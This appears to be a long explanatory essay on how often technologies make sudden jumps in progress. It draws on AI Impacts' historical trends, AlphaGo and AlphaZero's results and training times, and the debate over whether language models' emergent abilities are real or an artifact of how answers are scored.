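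On cost, the jump disappears. AI Impacts compared the price, in 2014 dollars, of explosive power equal to one ton of TNT:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, with development costs shared among nine bombs | $111,000 |

By this estimate, the first atomic bombs cost at least as much as TNT and possibly much more. The evidence is poor, though, partly because the 1920 prices cover only the explosive material, while the 1946 prices cover whole bombs. The $16,800 figure is based on a guess by the pilot of the Nagasaki mission, who reportedly told an admiral just before take-off that his bomb had cost about $25 million. AI Impacts also had too few early prices to fit a trend, so one can say only that no jump in cost is visible.

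In 1945 the atomic bomb caused a jump in explosive power per unit of weight, but not per dollar, because its great advantage was how little it weighed for its power. One aircraft could carry a bomb as powerful as thousands of tons of TNT.

### Ten large jumps

Across the 38 trends, the researchers found 88 jumps of ten years or more. Most were small or followed an irregular trend. Fourteen were both large and robust. Ten events produced these fourteen jumps, because one event can set records on several measures.

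| Event | Year | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | about 8,500 |
| Steamship Great Eastern | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
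| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | about 130 |
| Atomic bomb | 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| R-7 missile | 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A copper-oxide ceramic | 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contain at least one large, robust jump. The average trend had about 0.001 such jumps a year, which is a 0.1% chance in any one year and about a 2% chance over twenty years. Although rare, these jumps made up 14% of all the progress in an average trend.

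The researchers got the 0.1% figure by averaging the rates for each trend, so a trend that spans a century counts as much as one that spans ten millennia. When they pooled all the years instead, the rate fell to around 0.02%, though AI Impacts warns that thousands of early years with poor data lower the pooled figure. Neither number is obviously the right one for a young technology like AI.

The chance also applies to a single measure, and AI forecasters watch many. If someone followed fifty unrelated measures for ten years, each with a 0.1% chance a year of a large jump, the chance of seeing at least one would be about 39%. Real measures tend to move together, which lowers that figure. Even so, a jump on any one of many measures is much less surprising than a jump on one chosen in advance.

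*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) also reports that the rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those 15 a sharp change coincided with a jump. Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are the clearest example. Physicists had understood a 1957 theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at 35 kelvin, and the following year another reached 93. The record temperature had risen by 0.41 kelvin a year before these discoveries, and it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. The belief in a 30-kelvin limit is also a fair example of the kind of expert error Russell had in mind, although the limit stood for 29 years before anyone broke it.

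If the pattern holds, we should expect faster progress after a jump. Grace called it a quick observation that still needs checking, and the same people judged by eye both where a trend bent and where it jumped. One exception is the height record set by Egyptian pyramids, which rose from 62.5 metres to 146.5 within about a century of Djoser's pyramid but then stood for nearly four thousand years.

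### Jumps that a second trend gives away

Four of the ten events concern speed across the Atlantic. Ships held every record until something faster could make the whole crossing. According to Grace, aircraft had been improving steadily for years before the 1919 flight, but none counted toward the record until one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without landing.

The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft flew at about 30 miles an hour, the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it had had the range to cross the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump. Aircraft took another sixteen years to reach that range and kept getting faster, so when John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a converted bomber, all of that ordinary progress showed up in the Atlantic speed record at once. They averaged 106 knots, against 26 for the best liner.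 Liners had been gaining about 0.22 knots a year, which put the aircraft 351 years ahead of them.

With missiles the jump was unavoidable. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts like a thrown stone, so a slow one cannot go far. If one ignores air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees, the best angle for distance, lands at a distance R if its horizontal speed is

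$$v = \sqrt{\frac{gR}{2}}$$

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For the shortest Atlantic crossing, about 2,600 kilometres, this gives roughly 7,000 knots. The record before the missile was 288 knots, set by an airliner. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*, the first missile would have had to travel at less than 2,314 knots to be under a century ahead of trend, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres. Any missile that could cross the ocean at all was bound to produce a large jump.

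Somebody who plotted only the record for crossing the Atlantic would have had no warning of the jump. Plotting the speed of rockets as well would have shown a line that started low and climbed faster than the line for aircraft. Grace argues that a person with both lines could have predicted the jump and roughly how big it would be. She was explaining it afterwards, and we don't know how many other steep lines of the 1940s weren't followed by a jump. But anyone worried about a sudden jump in some ability can still use this idea, by looking for a method that is worse than the best one but improving faster, then asking what is keeping it from competing.

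This would not have helped with the atomic bomb before December 1938. Until chemists discovered fission, there was no second line to plot.

### Image recognition and chess

AI Impacts examined two measures of AI. One was the error rate in ImageNet, a yearly contest in which programs labelled photographs. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won by a wide margin, and many people date the rise of deep learning from that win. AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% of the pictures, compared with 25.8% for the best entry in 2011 and 28.2% for the best in 2010.

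AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet three, four or six years ahead of trend, depending on how the error rate is expressed. The error rate had been falling by 2.4 percentage points a year. AlexNet cut it by 9.4 points, nearly four years' progress, in one year, which put it about three years ahead. But cutting errors from 50% to 49% is surely easier than cutting them from 2% to 1%, so the paper also uses the logarithm of the error rate, which gives four years, and its reciprocal, which gives six.

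All three figures fall short of the ten years that AI Impacts required, but the contest made ten years very hard to reach. On the raw percentage, a program would have had to make eleven years' progress in one year, or 26.4 points. Only 25.8 points of error were left, so even a program that labelled every picture correctly would not have qualified. On the logarithm, it would have had to cut the error rate to about 10%, and on the reciprocal to about 13%. The trend was also only two years old, with a single step from one contest to the next. AlexNet was ahead of this very short trend, and its failure to reach ten years is weak evidence that deep learning arrived smoothly.

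Chess has a much longer record. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against each other and rates them on the Elo scale, on which the gap between two ratings predicts the result. The top rating was 1,631 when the list began in 1984, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Adrien (2024), writing for the site Techno-Science, puts the top rating forty years later at 3,586. The average gain was 49 points a year.

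AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports that the largest departure from trend between 1984 and 2018 was a four-year jump in 2008. Part of the jump occurred because the testers moved some programs to faster computers at about the time a strong new program, Rybka 3, took the lead. A ten-year jump would have required a program to gain about 540 rating points in a year, enough for an expected score of about 96% in a match against the previous champion program. Such a gain would have been large but possible, so the smooth record in chess means more than the one in image recognition.

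In the best-known event in computer chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue is not on this list because it was a purpose-built machine, and the Swedish association tests programs on standard hardware. Beating Kasparov would not have required a jump in any case. Programs that improve by 49 points a year will eventually pass the best human, and the public will hear about their progress only when they do.

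### How far to trust the frequencies

The researchers looked for jumps by gathering about ninety suggestions from friends, Facebook, Quora and image searches for abrupt graphs. Discover reported that they offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. They then studied the cases for which they could find data. Because this search favored jumps, AI Impacts calls its frequencies a loose upper bound for similar technologies. However, the researchers followed some trends for only a short period and could have missed jumps outside it, which would bias the frequencies downward.

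Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who also contributed to the AI Impacts project, tried to remove the bias. For *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020), he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. He read up on each one and judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the list.

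To compare this with AI Impacts, he guessed that a closer look would confirm a third of the 12 as large and robust. That would be 4 out of 50, which he rounded to roughly 10%, compared with 32% in the original study. For technologies that do jump, he estimated the chance of a jump at about 1% a year, so the overall chance is again about 0.1% a year.

The match with AI Impacts' 0.1% is weaker than it looks. Sempere got his 1% by measuring the time to each technology's first jump, counting from 1750 or from its invention if that was later, and leaving out printing. When he included printing and counted from the first mention of each technology, the rate fell to about 0.1%, before allowing for the technologies that never jump. His guess of a third has slightly better support. One of the AI Impacts researchers replied that the team had examined seven of the technologies that Sempere thought had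 plausibly made big jumps, and had confirmed three. Seven cases are too few to settle much, but they make it likely that the share of technologies with a clear, large jump is closer to a tenth than to a third.

Choosing a different measure can change the result as much as choosing a different technology. The first Atlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. AI Impacts measured the speed of a 140-character message and found a jump of more than two thousand years, but Grace notes that a ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. The result also depends on the curve used for past progress. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead if ships had been growing by a steady percentage, but only 11 or 13 years ahead on a curve that steepens over time, which fits the earlier naval ships better. The ship was also a commercial failure, and nobody surpassed it for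 some forty years, so its place among the ten is weak evidence about the general state of shipbuilding.

Large jumps were also more common in measures that few people were trying to improve for their own sake. AI Impacts separated product features, such as the size of a ship, from product performance, meaning measures close to the product's purpose, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day. The 16 trends in product features had 32 large jumps, while the six trends in product performance had none. A chess rating is close to the purpose of a chess program, which may be one reason it rose so evenly. Many AI benchmarks are harder to classify, because a laboratory may ignore one for years and then train for it.

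The biggest obstacle to applying these results to AI may be that they measure jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. The Eiffel Tower raised the height record from 169 metres to 300, not quite double, and AI Impacts put it about ten thousand years ahead, though that figure is not robust. In 1957 scientists shot metal pellets into space that travelled more than 600 times as far as the previous altitude record, but this put them only 35 years ahead. Buildings had hardly grown taller for millennia, whereas rockets were improving fast, so the pellets' much larger gain equalled fewer years of progress.

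AI has been improving fast too. A commenter on Sempere's post imagined a secret American project that had spent a trillion dollars on an AI system when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. AI training was then growing so fast that this ten-thousandfold leap would have been slightly less than four years ahead of trend, and AI Impacts would not have counted it even as a small jump. The rarity of 100-year jumps is therefore very little evidence about whether AI could make a ten-thousandfold leap.

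Another commenter went further and called the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress almost useless for judging risk. He argued that a historian who digs enough can make nearly anything look continuous by finding a few specialists who watched a number creep upwards. He asked whether progress in large ships had been continuous for the Aztecs. Sempere answered that he had not done that kind of digging, and that he still counted radar, for instance, as a jump even though it had gone through several versions during the war. The objection still holds for people who don't follow a trend, because they get no warning from it. The Aztecs had no way to follow European shipbuilding.

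The two groups leaned in different directions on what their numbers implied for AI. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's) calls the chance of a large jump in any given technology "quite low". It finds the arguments for treating AI as an exception uncompelling, "but not decisively so". Sempere had put the chance that AI is the kind of technology that jumps at 10%, and he raised it to 30%. If AI is that kind of technology, he put the chance of a jump at perhaps 2% a year, which works out at about 0.6% a year overall. He said that he had not raised his estimate in a principled way and that more thought might change the figure a good deal.

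## Go programs: AlphaGo's victory and AlphaZero's hours of training

In October 2015, AlphaGo became the first computer program to beat a professional at the full-sized board game Go without a head start. The president of the British Go Association called it a "large, sudden jump in strength". Two years later a successor, AlphaZero, started from random moves and overtook a champion chess program after about four hours of training, which seems to match Russell's "hours". DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, developed both programs.

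Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and each other's stones. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. The number of extra stones needed to make a game even measures the gap in skill between two players, and one stone makes up for roughly one amateur rank.

### Forecasts before 2016

Go programs were weak for decades. The winner of the 1994 world championship for programs lost all three games against young human players, despite a 15-stone handicap in its favor. The biggest advance before AlphaGo was Monte Carlo tree search, which the French programmer Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006. This method evaluates a position by playing it out to the end many times, partly at random, and counting the wins.

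In early 2014 Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, was given a head start of four stones and beat the Japanese professional Norimoto Yoda. A reporter asked Coulom when a program would win without a head start. He said maybe ten years, adding that he did not like to make predictions, but a program did it about a year and a half later.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo, says that people had believed such a win to be "at least a decade away" and cites three works for this. Two of them, by Jonathan Schaeffer (2000) and Martin Müller (2002), date from a time when a forecast of at least a decade would have been correct. The third is the 2014 magazine article with Coulom's guess. That July, an article by Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) ran in IEEE Spectrum under the hopeful line "AIs may use randomness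 to finally master this ancient game".

Other forecasts were closer. Atlas Obscura's *Finally, A Computer Beat a Human Champion in the Game of Go* quotes Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, who complained in 2007 that "the best Go programs still can't beat good human players". Hsu too expected a machine to do it in about ten years, and in his case that was nearly right. Miles Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), published the day before AlphaGo's most famous match, collects more forecasts. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in playing strength and predicted a superhuman program in four years. In 2015 Michael Bowling, whose own program had essentially solved a form of poker, predicted that it would take five years at most.

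Brundage complained that people who called the win a surprise had chosen experts who supported that view, but his own list is hand-picked too. He also admitted that progress slowed after 2011, so Yamashita would probably have given a later date if he had repeated his forecast in early 2015. Nobody had properly surveyed the field. None of these people thought the problem was impossible. They disagreed about whether it would take a few years or ten, and Coulom, who had built one of the strongest programs, gave the longest estimate.

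### How AlphaGo chooses a move

In principle a computer could find perfect play by following every sequence of moves to the end of the game. If each position offers *b* moves and a game lasts *d* turns, there are about *b* to the power *d* sequences. With the figures that Silver and colleagues give for chess (35 moves, 80 turns) and Go (250 moves, 150 turns), that makes

$$35^{80} \approx 10^{124} \quad \text{for chess and} \quad 250^{150} \approx 10^{360} \quad \text{for Go}$$

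No computer can search the whole game tree of chess or Go, so a program has to consider fewer moves and stop before the end of the game. Chess programs stop early and use handwritten rules to estimate who is ahead. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist found rules that worked for Go, so programs had to learn to judge positions instead.

AlphaGo uses one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions. DeepMind trained the first, the policy network, on 30 million positions from games on KGS, an online Go server. It learned to predict human experts' moves and was right 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. A copy of it then played against older versions of itself, and DeepMind adjusted the copy after each game to make the winner's moves more likely. This copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without looking ahead,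 it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which ran 100,000 simulations for every move.

The value network estimates who will win from a given position. The researchers first trained it on the human games, but successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised games and judged new positions poorly. They then trained it on 30 million positions, each taken from a different game between copies of the improved policy network. After that, it did almost as well on new positions as on those it had trained on.

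A tree search combines the two networks. It runs many simulations, each of which follows a line of play from the current position. At every step, the simulation takes the move with the highest value of

$$Q + c\,\frac{P}{1+N}$$

Here *Q* is the average result of earlier simulations that went through the move, *P* is the probability the policy network gave it, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *c* sets how much the search explores. The search tries moves with a high *P* first, but a move's bonus shrinks with each visit, so the search keeps returning to it only if its results are good. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one fast game played from there to the end. It uses this average to update *Q* for every move that led to the position. When time is up, it plays the move the search has visited most.

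The policy network trained only on human games worked better in this search than the copy that could beat it. The researchers presumed this was because people choose a wider range of promising moves, whereas the copy had learned to concentrate on one.

### AlphaGo's results

Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone even when Crazy Stone had four extra stones, the head start it had needed against Yoda. A larger version of AlphaGo running on many machines won 77% of its games against the single-machine version.

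The larger version played Fan Hui, the European champion, from 5 to 9 October 2015 and won all five formal games. Fan won two of the five informal games, which allowed less time per move. *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) announced the result on 27 January 2016. Anyone outside DeepMind who predicted in the intervening months when a program would beat a professional was predicting an event that had already happened.

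In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. A later version beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017.

### Whether AlphaGo was a jump

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that programs were already better than human beginners by 1987 and became superhuman in 2017. Ranks rise from 30 kyu, where beginners start, to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan to 7 dan, a total of 36 steps. According to Brundage, an experimental version of the program Zen briefly reached the 7-dan range on KGS in January 2016. Programs other than AlphaGo had therefore climbed at most 36 ranks in 29 years, or about 1.2 a year. The rate was perhaps closer to one a year, because they had started somewhat above the lowest rank.

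Single-machine AlphaGo won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone even when Crazy Stone started with extra stones. The stones are worth four ranks and the win rate about one more, so AlphaGo was about five ranks ahead. On the earlier trend, five ranks would have taken four or five years. The version that beat Lee was stronger. Brundage put Lee's rating at around 3,500, on a scale where AlphaGo's best version of October 2015 scored somewhat over 3,000 and a rank is worth 230 points. A program that could beat Lee was therefore perhaps eight ranks ahead of Crazy Stone, or six to eight years ahead of trend. Both leads are below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a jump.

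This estimate is rough and depends on which years set the trend. AlphaGo would be further ahead of a trend based only on the slow years just before 2015. But other programs had also begun to improve faster, because their developers were adding neural networks. One or two people at Facebook had improved their program, darkforest, by two or three dan within a few months.

Brundage also asked how much of AlphaGo's lead came from new ideas. DeepMind had put 15 to 20 people on the project, far more than earlier Go programs had. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 280 graphics processors (GPUs), which run neural networks quickly. Brundage could find no other Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs. In DeepMind's own tests, more hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional strength. Brundage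 concluded that with a single GPU, AlphaGo would have been only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen.

He probably overstated hardware's role a little. In those tests AlphaGo had two seconds per move, while Crazy Stone and Zen had earned their ratings with about five. Going from one machine to many used most of the extra hardware but added only about one rank. The single-machine version was already about five ranks ahead with 8 GPUs, while the largest version of Facebook's program had 64. AlphaGo was still stronger than every other program when the fast games were switched off and only the value network judged positions. So the new networks probably account for most of the lead, and DeepMind's staff and money probably explain why it came in 2015 instead of a few years later.

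Brundage's point about timing matters more for other forecasts. He argued that if DeepMind had started the project ten or twenty years later, the same method might have gone from amateur to superhuman play in one jump, because much faster hardware would have been available. If he is right, the size of a jump depends partly on how long the necessary hardware has existed before someone develops a method that can use it.

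### AlphaZero's four hours

AlphaGo first learned from human games. In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing against itself. That December, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

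AlphaZero starts with the rules and a network whose settings are random. The network gives both a probability for each move, *p*, and an expected result, *v*. In each training game the program plays both sides with the help of a tree search, which yields better move probabilities, *π*, than the network gives alone. Once the game has a result, *z*, training adjusts the network to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \pi \cdot \log p$$

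along with a small penalty on large settings. The first part is large when the network misjudges who will win, and the second is smallest when its move probabilities match those from the search. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

A year later, DeepMind published a fuller account, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), in the journal Science. The two papers give the same training times for chess and shogi, apart from rounding, but very different ones for Go.

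| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program to overtake | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo, as it played Lee Sedol |
| Time to overtake it, 2017 preprint | 4 hours | under 2 hours | 8 hours |
| Time to overtake it, 2018 paper | 4 hours | 2 hours | 30 hours |
| Full training, 2017 preprint | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Full training, 2018 paper | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |

The slower Go run of 2018 overtook AlphaGo in fewer training steps, 74,000 instead of 165,000, but each step took more than eight times as long. The training time therefore depended on how DeepMind set up the run as well as on how hard the game is.

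The four-hour figure is also based on test games played at one second per move. In *AlphaZero Chess*, a news report on Chess.com, Doggers says AlphaZero beat Stockfish by 64 points to 36 after four hours of training, but the version that played that match had trained for the full nine hours.

In both papers 5,000 processors of a type that Google had designed for neural networks, called TPUs, generated the training games. Elapsed time is what a clock on the wall shows, and machine time multiplies it by the number of processors:

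$$4\ \text{hours} \times 5{,}000\ \text{processors} = 20{,}000\ \text{processor-hours}$$

One such processor would have needed about two years and three months. For Go, the times in the two papers come to 40,000 and 150,000 processor-hours, and the larger figure equals 17 years on one processor. A few dozen more TPUs did the training, adding little to these totals. In the four hours of chess, AlphaZero played roughly 19 million games against itself, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 5,000 years.

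The four hours of machine time also leave out the earlier research. AlphaZero used a form of the tree search that Coulom had introduced eleven years earlier, and DeepMind had already tuned most of its settings for AlphaGo Zero. Programs had played chess better than any human for years, so it was not an "impossible" problem by then. Unlike Szilard in 1933, DeepMind already had the means to test its idea when the four hours began.

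The short training times do show how quickly a general method can spread to new games. Shogi programs had only recently beaten human champions, after long work on rules specific to the game, and AlphaZero overtook the best program in two hours with almost no adjustment for shogi. But Go, chess and shogi all have exact rules and clear outcomes, so a computer can produce millions of practice games and score them without human help. If each trial had taken a week in a laboratory, 5,000 processors would not have shortened the wait as much.

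### The matches against Stockfish

In their 2017 match, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, told Chess.com that the conditions made the result "not particularly meaningful". A fixed minute per move kept Stockfish from spending extra time at critical moments, an ability its programmers had worked hard to develop. The version used was a year old, ran on more search threads than anyone had properly tested, and had far too little memory for storing positions it had already examined. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. He also called the four hours of learning "highly misleading" given the hardware.

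The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected that AlphaZero had used a Google supercomputer while Stockfish was "basically running on what would be my laptop". This confuses the hardware used for training with the hardware used in the match. AlphaZero trained on thousands of processors but played the match on one machine with four. Stockfish had 64 threads, more than any laptop had at the time.

chess24, a chess news site, reported that some enthusiasts thought Stockfish might have won under fair conditions. DeepMind's 2018 paper answered them with a match of 1,000 games. Each side had three hours per game and 15 seconds more for each move, and Stockfish ran on the same number of processor cores as in the computer championship it had won. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Silver and colleagues also reported wins against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong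 library of openings.

Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%, but AlphaZero still won. Its score fell from 64% to about 57%, and its Elo lead shrank from about 100 points to about 52. The lead in the rematch equaled about one year of ordinary progress at the Swedish list's average gain of 49 points a year. Frequent draws hold down rating gaps at this level, and the two sets of ratings are not strictly comparable. Even so, the result does not look like a jump in playing strength. AlphaZero's lead was much larger in shogi, where it won 91% of its games against Elmo.

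### Strong play and solved games

Nobody has solved chess or Go in the strict sense of working out perfect play, and superhuman programs can still lose badly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave, Russell and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that builds on AlphaGo's methods. Their program loses to human amateurs, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by luring it into losing a large ring of stones. KataGo's developer added such positions to its training, but in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), new attacks of the same kind still won 65% of games against one improved version and 56% against a later one.

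## Language models: abilities that seem to appear suddenly

DeepMind built AlphaGo to play one game and could track its progress by its rating, whereas a laboratory trains a language model to predict text and finds out only afterwards what else it can do. Developers can forecast fairly accurately how well the next model will predict text, but they have had much less success forecasting particular abilities, such as adding numbers. Since 2022 researchers have disagreed about whether such abilities arrive suddenly or only look sudden because of how people score them.

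### Scaling laws

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its prediction error, or loss, on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. If that probability was 50%, the loss is about 0.69, and if it was 90%, the loss is about 0.11. The average loss over a large body of text falls smoothly as training compute grows, roughly as

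$$\text{loss} = \left(\frac{c}{C}\right)^{a}$$

where *C* is the compute and *c* and *a* are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. If *a* is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%. Researchers call this regularity a scaling law. Similar laws hold for the amount of training data and for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare the three to ingredients in a chemical reaction, because a shortage of one limits what a developer gains from the others.

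Scaling laws made it less risky to spend large sums on bigger models, since a laboratory could estimate a model's prediction error, called its loss, before training it. But the loss is an average, and Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting it to forecasting the weather, where the average for a season is easier to forecast than any one day. Adding three-digit numbers is a tiny part of predicting text, so a model can get much better at it with hardly any effect on the average loss.

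### Scores that stay near chance and then rise

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They plotted scores against model size and training compute for several families of models. On dozens of tasks, scores stayed near chance until models reached a certain size, then rose well above chance.

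One example is arithmetic in GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI published in eight sizes in 2020. The testers showed the model a few solved problems before giving it a new one, a method called few-shot prompting. Ganguli and colleagues report that no version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got more than 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Wei and colleagues list four- and five-digit addition and subtraction as an ability of only the largest version.

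OpenAI's researchers checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers by searching its training data for 2,000 three-digit additions from their test. They found only 17 (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it attempted the calculation.

The other well-known example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%. According to Ganguli and colleagues, versions of DeepMind's model Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the full version, with 280 billion, scored 60%. But Wei and colleagues mention that the second-largest Gopher had only 7 billion parameters. Nobody had tested a Gopher between those two sizes, so the score could have risen quite evenly across the fortyfold gap rather than jumping suddenly.

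A third case resembles Rutherford's in a small way. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one example, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Its developers suggested that this might be because GPT-3 reads text in only one direction, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both. Google's PaLM, which also reads in one direction, later passed the test with 540 billion parameters. Anyone who had taken the developers' suggestion as settled would have expected more scaling to fail.

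The size at which an ability appears also changes with the training method. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where two larger models, GPT-3 and Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA, had not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason. Researchers at first found that training on written instructions helped only models with at least 68 billion parameters, but others soon got it to work with 11 billion. A threshold found in one family of models is therefore a poor guide to the smallest model that could ever have the ability.

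These curves compare models of different sizes, not progress over time. OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 for the same paper, and the step from 8% to 80% took about 13 times as much compute. Whether the public sees a jump depends on how much compute increases between releases. A laboratory that released a new model after each 20% increase would spread that step over about 14 releases.

### The mirage argument

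In 2023 three computer scientists at Stanford, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the sharp rises came mainly from the way researchers had scored the answers. An exact-match score gives a point only if the whole answer is right. If the answer has *L* symbols and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

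$$P(\text{whole answer right}) = p^{L}$$

For an answer of ten symbols this gives:

| Chance that each symbol is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

The first and last columns change evenly down to the 90% row, while the middle column stays near zero and then rises sharply. Suppose a laboratory releases one model a year, each matching the next row of the table. By the method AI Impacts used for its 38 trends, the model at 90% is nearly six years ahead of the earlier trend on the exact-match score. The same model, giving the same answers, is exactly on trend when scored by the number of wrong symbols.

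GPT-3's improvement at addition looks less sudden when we do this calculation backwards. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, a score of 1% means that each digit was right about 22% of the time, where guessing gives 10%. Scores of 8% and 80% correspond to 43% and 93% per digit. These figures are rough, since some sums have four digits and a mistake in carrying affects more than one digit. Schaeffer and colleagues also say the independence assumption is false, but they found that the formula reproduces the shape of the published curves.

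They add two other causes. Researchers tested too few large models, as with Gopher, and used too few questions. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right will score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time, which makes it look as if it lacks the ability altogether.

### Tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four versions of GPT-3, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When only exact answers counted as correct, performance on the longer answers rose sharply with model size. The researchers then scored the same answers by edit distance, and the improvement became smooth. Edit distance is the number of symbols that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer. When they added more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy also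 fell with answer length about as fast as the formula predicts.

This test is limited because it covers only four model sizes, with a 26-fold gap between the two largest. Four points can lie on a smooth curve even if performance changed abruptly between two of them.

The researchers also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks on which Wei and colleagues had found many of their examples. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade. The multiple-choice grade gives a point if the model assigns the right option the highest probability. With two options, a model that raises its probability for the right one from 40% to 49% gets no credit, but it gets full credit at 51%. The Brier score, which in this case is the squared difference between that probability and 1, improves from 0.36 to 0.26 and then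 to 0.24. When the researchers rescored LaMDA with the Brier score on tasks where it had shown emergent abilities, the sharp rises disappeared.

The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of BIG-Bench's tasks use those two scores. The researchers also warn that some sharp rises may be due to chance, since there are about a million combinations of task, score and model family to search. But their own figures (220 tasks, 40 scores and 10 families) multiply to 88,000, which is still a large number to search.

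Finally, they created apparent emergent abilities in vision models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct pictures, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the pictures whose error was below a cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect by giving networks credit only for classifying several handwritten characters in a row correctly. These experiments show that the choice of score can make an ability seem to emerge suddenly, but not that this happened in any particular language model.

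In their paper, Schaeffer and colleagues similarly say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. In an interview with Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Rylan Schaeffer went further: "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric."

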